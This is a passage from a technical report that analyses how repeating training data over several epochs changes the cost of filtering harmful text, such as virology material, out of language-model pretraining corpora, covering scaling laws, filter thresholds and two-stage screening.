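At four epochs, for example, a token is worth about 3.7 fresh tokens. Removing it frees four places in the token budget, which are filled by extra repeats of the remaining tokens. Each extra repeat is worth about 0.82 of a fresh token, or 3.3 in total, so the net loss is roughly 0.4 of a fresh token.

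The table below is a calculation from the law. Nobody has measured these costs directly.

| Epochs | Value of a unique token over the run (V) | Value of one more pass (w) | Effective tokens lost per token removed | Effective data lost if 10% of unique tokens go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 6.62 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 2.3% |
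| 10 | 7.81 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 2.9% |
| 16 | 10.58 | 0.38 | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 15.17 | 0.08 | 12 | 7.9% |

The last column scales up the effect of a very small cut, so it slightly understates the effect of losing a full 10%. The exact losses are 1.3% at four epochs, 4.6% at 16 and 8.2% at 40. At one epoch, the loss is zero if the developer has spare text of the same quality. Without spare text, it is only 0.04%, because repeating a small part of the corpus is almost as good as adding new text.

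As the number of epochs grows, the loss approaches 10%. At that point extra passes add nothing, so the developer can't use them to make up for any of the missing text.

A filter with a 1% false-positive rate reduces the effective data by about 0.12% when training runs for four epochs, and by 0.43% at 16 epochs. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used removed 8.42% of documents. If those documents were of average length and the team had trained for four epochs instead of about one, removing them would have reduced the effective data by about 1%.

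Microsoft AI averaged 5.28 passes over its mathematics text. If mathematics were the whole corpus, losing 10% of it would reduce the effective data by 1.6%, or by 2.3% at the company's limit of eight repetitions.

### Converting effective data into loss

A fall in effective data raises only the last term of the scaling law, B/D′^b. For small changes, the percentage rise in that term is b times the percentage fall in D′. For C4, Muennighoff and colleagues use:

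L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.35 + 1488/D′^0.35

The result is in nats (natural-log units) per token, so a rise of 0.01 means the model assigns about 1% less probability to the correct next token on average.

For the 8.7-billion-parameter model, with 178 billion training tokens and four epochs, the data term is about 0.164 out of a total loss of roughly 2.2. Losing 10% of the unique tokens lowers effective data by 1.3%, which raises the data term by about 0.46%, or 0.0008 nats. The same cut raises the loss by 0.003 nats at 16 epochs and 0.007 nats at 40.

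These numbers are small, and they shrink as training runs grow. At 30 trillion tokens the formula gives a data term of only 0.026, about a sixth as large, so the same percentage cut would raise the loss by about a sixth as much. This is only a rough guide, because 30 trillion tokens is far outside the range of the experiments.

Average loss also doesn't show damage in particular subjects, such as the damage Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter did to biology. The scaling law measures data only in tokens, so a virology paper counts no more than a recipe of the same length.

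### How reliable is the constant?

The value of 15.4 for R* depends on the rest of the formula. Muennighoff and colleagues discounted parameters as well as tokens, on the theory that a model can be too large for its corpus. In their law, parameters beyond about one for every 20 unique tokens are worth progressively less. When they discounted only tokens, R* was 2.9 and the formula fit the runs slightly less well.

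The parameter discount also increases the effect of lost tokens on the model's loss, because the same model becomes more oversized for a smaller corpus. Including it raises that effect in the four-epoch example from 0.0008 nats to 0.0028. The discount makes no difference to a model like MAI-Base-1, which has hundreds of unique tokens for each parameter it uses.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that the basic scaling law Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from another team's runs on C4 explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch results. Refitting the law to those results raised this to 99% and made the parameter discount negligible, which suggests that the discount had mostly been correcting for the poor initial fit.

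Lovelace and colleagues also ran their own experiments, training models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the token discount to several sets of runs, and each set gives a different cost for losing 10% of the unique tokens:

| Runs behind the fit | R* | Cost at 4 epochs | At 10 epochs | At 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, tokens and parameters | 15.4 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
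| Muennighoff and colleagues, tokens only | 2.9 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| The same team's runs, refitted by Lovelace and colleagues | 23.8 | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| FineWeb, standard settings | 7.8 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| FineWeb-Edu, standard settings | 7.5 | 2.3% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 4.6% |

The costs are again calculated from the formula. The tokens-only fit with R* at 2.9 deserves little weight because it relies on the same poor starting point. The other fits give a cost of between 0.8% and 2.3% at four epochs. FineWeb-Edu, which is more heavily filtered for quality, gives almost the same cost as FineWeb, so the training settings seem to matter more here than the choice between these two corpora.

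### When more passes make a model worse

A more basic flaw in the effective-data formula is that it implies an extra pass can be useless but never harmful. Real models can overfit, meaning they memorise the training text and get worse at predicting other text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with standard settings. As they added epochs, loss fell at first but then rose. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, and left most of the affected runs out of their fit.

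Lovelace and colleagues model the damage with a separate penalty. The simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + P × R × N/U

Here D is the total number of training tokens, with repeats counted at full value. P is a fitted constant, and the penalty grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. On runs with repeated text, this version explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A more flexible version, which puts exponents on R, N and U, explained over 99%.

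With N and D fixed, losing unique tokens changes only the penalty, which rises because there are more repeats and more parameters per unique token. At four epochs, losing 10% of the unique text raises R from 3 to 3.44 and N/U by 11%, so the penalty rises by 28%.

Lovelace and colleagues estimate that the penalty for repeating data is 0.135 nats for a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million unique tokens. The more flexible version of their formula predicts that losing 10% of the unique tokens would add another 0.045 nats. The older effective-data formula, fitted to the same runs, predicts an increase of only 0.013 nats. It could therefore understate the effect of losing tokens by a factor of three or more for a model this large relative to its corpus.

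The two approaches are harder to distinguish at more typical sizes. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model at four epochs, the simple formula gives a penalty of 0.0037 nats with the FineWeb constant, but only 0.0005 with the constant from Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. The effective-data estimate of 0.0008 falls between them.

#### Measuring the value of a repeat directly

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens without relying on a fitted law. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and also for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text. They then used the one-epoch runs to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run.

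A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. After that, the value fell faster than Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average at around four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, with R* at 15.4, puts that point at about 25 epochs.

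Their measurements also give a rough estimate of how much losing text reduces effective data. At 300 training tokens per parameter, a repeated token was worth on average about 0.9 of a fresh one over two epochs and 0.65 over eight. So if a developer who planned two epochs has only a quarter of the unique text and keeps the training run the same length, the run becomes eight epochs and effective data falls from 95% of the total to 69%. The older formula predicts a fall from 98% to 83%.

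At five tokens per parameter, repeated tokens had zero or negative value by eight epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a suitable comparison did worse than a single pass over the same text, which the effective-data formula can't represent.

Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of limiting overfitting, so their results probably overstate how much performance a developer who uses these methods would lose.

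### Do larger models make lost tokens more expensive?

If the corpus stays the same size, extra passes are a poorer substitute for filtered-out text when the model is larger, because a larger model memorises the text sooner. Chai and Xiong found that, on a billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion after about four.

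*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) reports the same pattern when a 100-million-token collection made up 80% of the training text. On Proof-Pile-2, which contains mathematical and scientific writing, 16 passes were better than eight for a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 nats lower than 16 did, with half as many training tokens. On biomedical text from PubMed, the best of the seven repetition counts first tested fell from 12 at 200 million parameters to eight at 520 million.

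In a case like that, repeating the remaining data more times to replace what a filter removed could make the model worse. The developer would do better to shorten the run, add another kind of text, or change the training settings. The cost table doesn't cover these choices because it assumes a fixed total.

Xu and colleagues studied the best result a developer could get with unlimited computing power. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the number of epochs and other settings for each combination. Cutting the corpus from 400 million tokens to 100 million raised the loss of larger models more, whereas the Chinchilla law implies the same increase for every model.

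They proposed a law called SoftQ, in which model size and unique data are no longer separate terms:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The fitted constant ρ controls how sharply the limiting factor switches from model size to data. The first part in the brackets dominates for a small model, so losing text matters little, while the second part dominates for a large one. When Xu and colleagues fitted the laws to the smaller corpora and predicted results at 400 million tokens, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for a law in the style of Muennighoff and colleagues.

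For an extremely large model, their fit gives a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, where U is in billions of tokens. Losing 10% of a 200-million-token corpus would raise the loss by 0.036 nats. This is far more than the 0.0008 in the earlier example, mainly because the corpus is tiny and the model has ample capacity.

A larger model on a proportionally larger corpus is a different case. When Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on Common Crawl text stayed close to four from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion. They conclude that what matters is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. In terms of N and U, that is:

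z = (epochs − 1) × N/U

The extra loss compared with fresh text was about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte. If Microsoft AI had trained on 7.5 trillion unique tokens for four epochs instead of about 29 trillion for one, z would be 0.014, based on the 35 billion parameters that the model uses for each token. The extra loss would be 0.0002 bits per byte, and losing 10% of the text would increase it by roughly 30%. This estimate applies the formula well beyond the range of models used to derive it, but it suggests that a few passes over a corpus of trillions of tokens would do little damage, even without much spare text.

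### Does stronger regularization make them cheaper?

Regularization is any technique that discourages a model from memorising its training text. The most common one, weight decay, pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. Developers often set it to 0.1 by habit, but Kim and colleagues found that their larger models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times as much, when they repeated 200 million tokens for eight epochs. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million at the standard setting, but loss kept falling as the models grew once the settings were tuned.

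Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty constant P by about 70%. In the earlier example of a 250-million-parameter model at eight epochs, their more flexible formula predicts that removing 10% of the unique tokens raises loss by about 0.045 nats with standard weight decay and 0.015 with the stronger setting. Strong regularization therefore considerably reduces the effect of removing tokens at a given number of epochs.

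But strong weight decay also makes it worthwhile to repeat the text more. For a corpus of 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ training operations, the best plan under Lovelace and colleagues' law is two epochs with standard weight decay, or six epochs and a smaller model with strong weight decay. Removing 10% of the text raises the loss by about 0.061 nats under the first plan and 0.055 under the second, so most of the protection from strong weight decay disappears. The model trained with strong weight decay is still much better, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) of 20.3 instead of 23.1.

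Strong weight decay is a bad choice when text is plentiful. In single-epoch training, it raised the loss at every compute budget Lovelace and colleagues tested. A developer would want it only when a run repeats its corpus several times.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, argue that earlier scaling laws make repetition look worse than it needs to be because they keep settings such as weight decay fixed while model size and the number of epochs change. On 100 million unique tokens, the method of Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at about 10¹⁹ operations, and the loss rose with more compute. Baron and colleagues adjusted the settings for each run and reached 3.27 nats with the same compute.

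Their formula implies that a developer who loses 10% of the unique tokens but keeps the model size and total training tokens fixed should raise weight decay by about 17%. None of the cost estimates above includes such an adjustment, so the true cost is probably somewhat lower for a developer who makes one.

Ensembling, which means training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions, also gets more out of scarce text. Baron and colleagues used it to bring the loss below 3.20 nats at 10²⁰ operations. Kim and colleagues estimate that ensembling and strong regularization together could match the standard method's best possible result with 5.17 times less data. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble eight times its size and kept 83% of the benefit.

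These methods produce a better model from the available text, but losing some of that text still makes the model worse. Under the effective-data formula, if a developer repeats the text until further passes add almost nothing, losing 10% of the unique tokens also loses 10% of the effective data, whatever the value of R*.

### Diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. Since different tokens are hidden on each pass, the same document gives the model a different prediction task each time. This might make repeated text more useful, so that losing some benign text would matter less.

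*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the effective-data formula to compare how much diffusion and autoregressive models gain from repeated text, and concludes that diffusion models gain more. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage with standard weight decay. On 100 million unique tokens, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for an autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for autoregressive, so most of the original gap had come from weak regularization. The autoregressive model's small lead may not be real, because the diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss.

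So losing benign tokens probably degrades a diffusion model less than a badly regularized autoregressive model, but there is little evidence of a large advantage over a well-tuned autoregressive model.

Random masking still helped on its own. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on both the normal text and a copy with some tokens masked. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. If that held for larger corpora, it would more than make up for a filter removing a tenth of the text. Training takes more compute, though, because the masked copy requires a second run through the model for each batch.

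### Repeating only part of the corpus

Developers often repeat only part of a corpus, as Microsoft AI did. Sedova and colleagues studied this arrangement in more than 2,000 training runs, mixing a small target collection with general text that never ran out. The best number of passes over the small collection reached 15 to 20, because the fresh general text slowed overfitting.

Their scaling law applies the effective-data formula to the small collection and counts the general text at full value. A developer could do the cost calculation for biology text in the same way, using the number of epochs for biology instead of the corpus average, but would need to refit the constant. Unique text still matters even when tolerance for repetition is high. For every model size that Sedova and colleagues plotted, the best achievable loss kept falling as they added unique target text.

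Chai and Xiong also found that repeating part of a corpus did about a quarter of the damage that their formula for a whole corpus predicts when scaled to the repeated share. Still, every mixture with repeats in these experiments did worse than fresh text, and concentrating the repeats on fewer documents raised the loss. In an earlier experiment that Muennighoff and colleagues cite, repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly degraded a model.

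The harm from repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on seven sources. By 16 epochs, loss on GitHub code had risen well above its lowest point, while loss on books hadn't risen. Repetition did more harm on more predictable sources. If a developer replaces filtered text by repeating what remains, a security filter that wrongly removes code may therefore do more harm than one that removes the same share of ordinary prose.

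### Experiments that combine filtering and repetition

No harm-filtering study cited here trains filtered models for many epochs. Chen and colleagues replaced the text they removed, and O'Brien and colleagues made only slightly more than one pass over their data. The closest experiments use quality filters.

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of a corpus that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, then trained on it for nearly two epochs. This improved scores on language tasks compared with using unfiltered text. Removing near-duplicates and repeating the remaining text for four epochs didn't help. They recommend reserving such filters for noisy corpora when text is scarce.

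Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality and mixed the best ones with general text, varying how strict the cutoff was. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, so models trained on it saw the same text many times. Drawing from the top 5% worked best early in training, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, models trained on the top 10% selection had a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text, compared with 2.80 for the top 1% alone.

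The text they let back in was merely lower quality. A harm filter with a looser threshold would also let back in some of the text the developer wanted to remove.

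## Should the threshold be relaxed as data is repeated more?

The threshold should be relaxed somewhat if the developer repeats text because the corpus is small. A developer who trains for longer on the same corpus has much less reason to change it. Losing benign text matters more when data is repeated, which is a reason to raise the threshold and remove fewer documents. But repetition also means that the model trains more times on every harmful document the filter missed.

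### The standard condition

Let v be the value of a benign token that the filter removes, and h the harm from a harmful token that it misses, measured in the same units. With base rate p, recall r and false-positive rate f, the filter's mistakes cost, per token of the corpus:

cost = p(1 − r)h + (1 − p)fv

Lowering the threshold raises r, which shrinks the first term, and raises f, which increases the second. The developer should keep going until the two changes cancel out:

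Δr/Δf = ((1 − p)/p) × (v/h)

The left side is the slope of the classifier's curve of recall against false-positive rate. Provost and Fawcett derive this condition for classifiers in general in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. In their example, negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is where the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is where the slope is 1/5, and the classifier flags far more. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies the same rule to choosing cut-offs for a liver-stiffness test.

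The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of benign tokens for each harmful one, which is 999 at a base rate of 0.1%. Rarer harmful text requires a steeper slope and a higher threshold.

The value v is that of the benign text with scores near the threshold, which may be worth much more or less than average text. It is close to zero if the developer has a large pool of similar text to replace what is removed, and otherwise depends on how well extra passes over the remaining data make up for the loss.

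The harm h is how much worse training on a missed token makes the finished model. The value of h depends on the kind of harm, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

Rearranging the condition gives a simpler rule, which is to lower the threshold until the marginal removal ratio, the number of extra benign tokens removed for each extra harmful one, reaches h/v. The imaginary classifier from earlier had marginal ratios of 1.4, 36 and 999 at its high, middle and low thresholds. A developer who thinks missing one harmful token is as bad as losing 100 benign ones should choose the middle threshold.

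Developers who never choose a value for h/v still imply one when they set a threshold. Youden's index, a common rule in medicine, picks the threshold with the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate, where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, this equates one missed harmful token with 999 lost benign ones. If developers instead choose the threshold with the best F1, and that F1 is 0.9, text right at the threshold has a 45% chance of being harmful, so a miss counts as only about 1.2 false positives. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* argues that researchers should state their cost ratio openly instead of using the index by default.

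### Three assumptions about repeated harm

Under the effective-data formula in the last section, losing a given share of the unique tokens reduces effective data by 3.7 times as much at 16 epochs as at four. If h stayed the same, a developer with an h/v of 100 at four epochs would have an h/v of 27 at 16. That is below 36, so the developer should move from the middle threshold to the high one. On the 10-trillion-token corpus, this would keep another 90 billion benign tokens and let through another 2.5 billion harmful ones.

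Whether h stays the same depends on how harm grows when the model rereads a missed document:

- If harm depends only on whether the model saw the document, h doesn't change and v/h rises 3.7-fold.
- If harm saturates in the same way as the value of repeated data, h rises 2.8-fold and v/h rises only 1.3-fold.
- If harm grows equally with every exposure, h rises fourfold and v/h falls by about 8%.

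These numbers apply when the developer trains on the same corpus for four times as long. A developer can also go from four epochs to 16 by keeping the training run the same length and using a corpus a quarter of the size. Each benign token is then four times as large a share of the corpus, so losing one does about 15 times as much damage as it would at four epochs.

| How harm grows | Change in v/h: same corpus, four times the training | Change in v/h: a quarter of the corpus, same training |
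|---|---|---|
| Only the first exposure counts | × 3.7 | × 15 |
| Saturates like the value of repeated data | × 1.3 | × 5.2 |
| Grows with every exposure | × 0.9 | × 3.7 |

With the smaller corpus, v/h rises in every row. Even in the last row, the model sees as many harmful tokens as before, because the filter misses a quarter as many documents and the model reads each one four times as often, but losing a given share of the benign text does 3.7 times as much damage. The developer who started with h/v at 100 should switch to the high threshold in all three rows, whereas with the longer run they should switch only in the first.

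The table is an illustration based on a fitted formula and assumed values for harm. The other plausible constants from the last section change the first column only slightly, to 3.2–3.9 in the top row and 0.8–1.0 in the bottom row. The units of v matter more. If v measures the increase in the model's loss instead of the share of effective data lost, the first column becomes 2.6, 0.9 and 0.6, because a shortage of data accounts for less of the loss in a longer run. In those units, training longer on the same corpus is a reason to lower the threshold slightly in two of the three cases.

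### Which assumption does the evidence favour?

The first assumption, that only the first exposure counts, fits the evidence least well. Models often forget text that they don't see again. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 256 copies each of book passages, biographies and test questions into training text. When they put the copies only in the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run, the finished model hadn't memorised them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports that a model almost completely forgot small amounts of leaked test material. In a 16-epoch run, the model trains on each missed document again in every epoch, including the last, so it has much less chance to forget.

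Memorisation also keeps growing well beyond the second exposure, which supports the third assumption. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that memorisation increased steadily with the number of epochs, and that no news article in one of its collections became significantly less memorised. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* found that the effect of training an OLMo 2 model on a document grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, the most it tested.

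Harm could grow faster than the number of exposures. Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model predicted Wikipedia passages detectably better after four copies, but a stricter test of memorisation showed no difference until 16. With 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of a person's details could get the model to supply a missing one almost every time. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) suggests that models become more efficient at memorising as training goes on. If so, later passes over a document the filter missed may add more to memorisation than earlier ones.

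However, adding copies to a fixed amount of training text differs somewhat from adding epochs. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had a weaker effect in a 500-billion-token run than in a 100-billion-token one. A developer who trains for longer on the same corpus also adds exposures to everything else, which dilutes the missed documents, so harm may grow less than fourfold. If the developer instead repeats a smaller corpus in a run of the same length, this dilution doesn't happen, because the missed documents that remain make up a larger share of the training.

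Memorising a document is also different from being able to use what's in it. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes models that learn to name the web page that answers a query. After 16 exposures to each training query, a 600-million-parameter model ranked the right page first 67.4% of the time, but repeating the same queries didn't help it with new ones. Spreading the same number of examples over 16 different queries for each page raised accuracy on new queries from 18.6% to 30.6%. Someone trying to build a weapon will ask questions that the missed documents don't answer word for word. If the result carries over, each rereading of a document adds less to what the model can do for that person, and the second assumption is closer to the truth.

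*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that the number of facts a model could memorise levelled off as epochs increased. But it used very small models and trained some of them for more than 1,000 epochs, so its results are weak evidence about the range from four to 16 epochs.

Dangerous knowledge probably falls between the second and third assumptions, but this is a guess based on studies of harmless text, none of which measured how a dangerous ability grows with the number of exposures.

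#### The first few missed documents

The condition also treats h as a constant, so that every missed token does the same harm. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found otherwise when they tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish by filtering a bilingual collection of children's stories. The filter became much less effective as soon as it missed a few Spanish stories. If the first few missed documents teach the model most of what it learns about a subject, raising recall from 95% to 99% is worth more than a constant h implies. This favors keeping the threshold low regardless of the number of epochs, provided that the classifier can reach such high recall.

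The models trained for a single epoch, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeating those few Spanish stories would have made things worse. A whole language is also an unusual thing to filter out, since even a handful of stories contains its most common words.

### Rathi and Radford's threshold sweep

The most direct test of different thresholds is Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They targeted medical content, mainly by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They set the threshold to remove from 3% to 50% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each setting, and measured how well the models predicted medical and non-medical text.

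An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but only some of everything else. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can then learn the other subjects from the text that remains. Their results partly support this. As the models grew, more aggressive filtering came closer to the best available combination of poor medical and good general performance, but it also made the models worse in both areas. Part of that decline may be due to less training, since filtered tokens in this experiment counted toward the training run even though the model learned nothing from them.

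The argument matters most for developers with poor classifiers. Rathi and Radford found that randomly flipping even a small share of their classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. They suggest compensating for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly everything, then training a larger model to recover what was lost. This only works if computing power can grow without limit and there is enough text to train the larger model. Their own experiments had plenty of text. By the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model in the sweep needed about 10 billion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu has more than a trillion.

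When the corpus can't grow, the developer can spend extra computing power only on a larger model or more epochs, and both eventually stop helping. Using fitted formulas, Chai and Xiong estimated that loss is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for a billion unique tokens, and at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for half a billion. Beyond those points, more computing power made the model worse however they divided it. So a filter that removed half of a billion-token corpus would also cut the size of the largest useful model by almost half, which matters because Rathi and Radford's argument depends on making the model bigger.

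Stronger regularization allows larger models, but the size of the corpus still limits how low their loss can go. Kim and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that an infinitely large, well-regularized model could reach, and how that limit falls as the corpus grows. Under their formula, removing half of a 200-million-token corpus raises the limit by about 0.27 nats, and removing 3% raises it by about 0.01. Removing half of a 10-trillion-token corpus would raise it by only about 0.02, but this extrapolates to a corpus thousands of times larger than any they tested.

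An aggressive threshold can still be right if h is high enough, but when text is limited, the developer can't rely on more computing power to make up for the text the filter removes.

### What quality filters suggest

Researchers have studied the same trade-off more thoroughly for filters that remove low-quality data. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained models that match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. One popular filter kept the best tenth. When models trained on 128 million examples in total, using the filtered set improved average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points over using the whole pool. After about 450 million examples, using the whole pool gave higher accuracy. By then, the models trained on the filtered set had seen each pair more than 30 times.

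After four passes, the models were already learning less from the best tenth of the pairs than from fresh pairs of much lower quality. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the best threshold depends on how much computing power is used for training. With one way of ranking the pairs, keeping the top 10% worked best for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs.

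Results for language models are mixed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of documents to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³, even without repetition. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend of this kind after allowing for noise.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) take the strongest position against filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, they argue that with enough computing power the best quality filter is no filter. On a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on the output of any of five standard filters. But for the 240 trillion tokens in their full collection, they predict that training on unfiltered text would take about 10³⁰ operations to overtake filtering,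 around 2,000 times as many as the largest run they cite.

These studies provide evidence only about v. They show that discarded text becomes more valuable as repetition makes the remaining text less useful, but they don't measure the harm that a harm filter is meant to prevent. They evaluate models by accuracy or prediction error, and training on an accurate guide to making a toxin can improve both.

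#### When repeating a strict selection works

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that strict filtering can improve results even when it means repeating data. They compared one pass over a large web corpus with ten passes over its best tenth, so the total amount of training was the same. With increased weight decay, the repeated tenth gave better results on a set of 22 tasks at several compute budgets. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling weight decay raised the ten-pass score from 0.489 to 0.523. One pass over fresh text of the same high quality did better still, scoring 0.550.

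This result depends on how poor the discarded text was, so it may not apply to a developer who filters strictly for harm and repeats whatever is left. By the effective-data formula, ten passes over the best tenth are worth about 7.8 passes' worth of fresh text. The single pass over the full corpus includes that tenth once, so the other nine-tenths have to supply the remaining 6.8 to match that. They supply less if their tokens are worth less than about three-quarters as much as the best ones, which is plausible for text that a quality classifier ranked below the top tenth.

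A harm filter selects by subject, so the benign text it removes may be at least as good as the text it keeps. If a token's quality simply scales its value, the same formula gives a rough test for a small cut. At four epochs, removing a token and repeating others in its place helps the model only if the token is worth less than 88% of an average one. At 16 epochs, the cut-off falls to 57%. Search-engine spam is probably below both cut-offs, but a good virology paper is above both, and a lot of mediocre web text is above the 16-epoch one.

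Fang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own result. When data is much scarcer than computing power, they expect repeating the looser selection a couple of times to beat repeating the strict one many times.

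## Can filters remove less benign text, or waste less of it?

Moving the threshold trades missed harmful text for lost benign text. To reduce both, a developer needs a better filter or an alternative to deleting flagged text.

### Screening in two stages

A check that uses little compute can clear most of the corpus, leaving a more compute-intensive classifier to run only on the suspicious remainder, where harmful documents are much more common. O'Brien and colleagues used their blocklist this way. Out of 100,000 documents from their corpus, the blocklist flags 8,420. Assuming, as estimated earlier, that about 1% of all the documents contain the target knowledge and that the blocklist catches 98% of those, about 960 of the flagged documents are targets and 7,460 are benign. Targets therefore make up 11.4% of the flagged documents, compared with about 1% of the corpus.

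The classifier then applies Bayes' rule again, starting from 11.4%. With its threshold at 0.5, it flagged about 940 of the 8,420. How many of those were targets depends on its recall, so here are three possibilities:

| Classifier's recall on what it reads | Targets removed | Benign documents removed | Precision | Targets left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 576 | 364 | 61% | 404 |
| 80% | 768 | 172 | 82% | 212 |
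| 95% | 912 | 28 | 97% | 68 |

A document in the corpus has odds of about 1 to 101 of being a target. The blocklist is 13 times as likely to flag a target as a benign document, so a document it flags has odds of 1 to 7.8. At 80% recall, the classifier is about 35 times as likely to flag a target as a benign document, so a document flagged by both has odds of 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance of being a target.

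The pipeline misses more targets than the blocklist alone, because the developer removes a document only if both stages flag it. At 80% recall in the second stage, the pipeline catches 98% × 80%, or 78%, of all targets. It keeps 7,288 benign documents that the blocklist alone would remove and lets through 192 more targets, which is 38 benign documents kept for each extra miss.

Screening also saves a little computation. The whole pipeline used 0.83% as much compute as training the model, and about two-thirds of that went on having large models write and label examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on flagged documents took only about 0.25%. If flagged documents are of average length, running it on every document would have taken just under 3%. For a model with five times as many parameters, such as MAI-Base-1, running the same classifier on the whole corpus would take less than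 1% of training compute. A developer at that scale could drop the blocklist and classify every document, including those with fewer than two listed terms, which the blocklist keeps from reaching the classifier.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

Combining two filters helps most when they make errors on different documents. Suppose each has 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and harmful text is 0.1% of the corpus. Either filter alone removes 25 benign tokens for each harmful one. If their errors are independent and the developer removes only what both flag, the false-positive rate drops to 0.04%, and 0.6 benign tokens are removed for each harmful one. But if the second filter also flags half of the first filter's false positives, the combined false-positive rate is 1%, and 16 benign tokens are removed for each harmful one.

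In practice, filters' errors overlap because the same documents are hard for every filter. A paper on gene therapy with harmless viruses contains enough virology terms to trigger a blocklist, and it also reads much like the papers a classifier has learned to flag. O'Brien and colleagues made this worse by building both their blocklist and their classifier from the same collection of expert-selected papers. They acknowledge that this material was almost entirely scientific and that the classifier might do badly on other kinds of writing. The web pages they added to its training examples couldn't teach it much about what the blocklist misses, because the blocklist had already flagged all of them.

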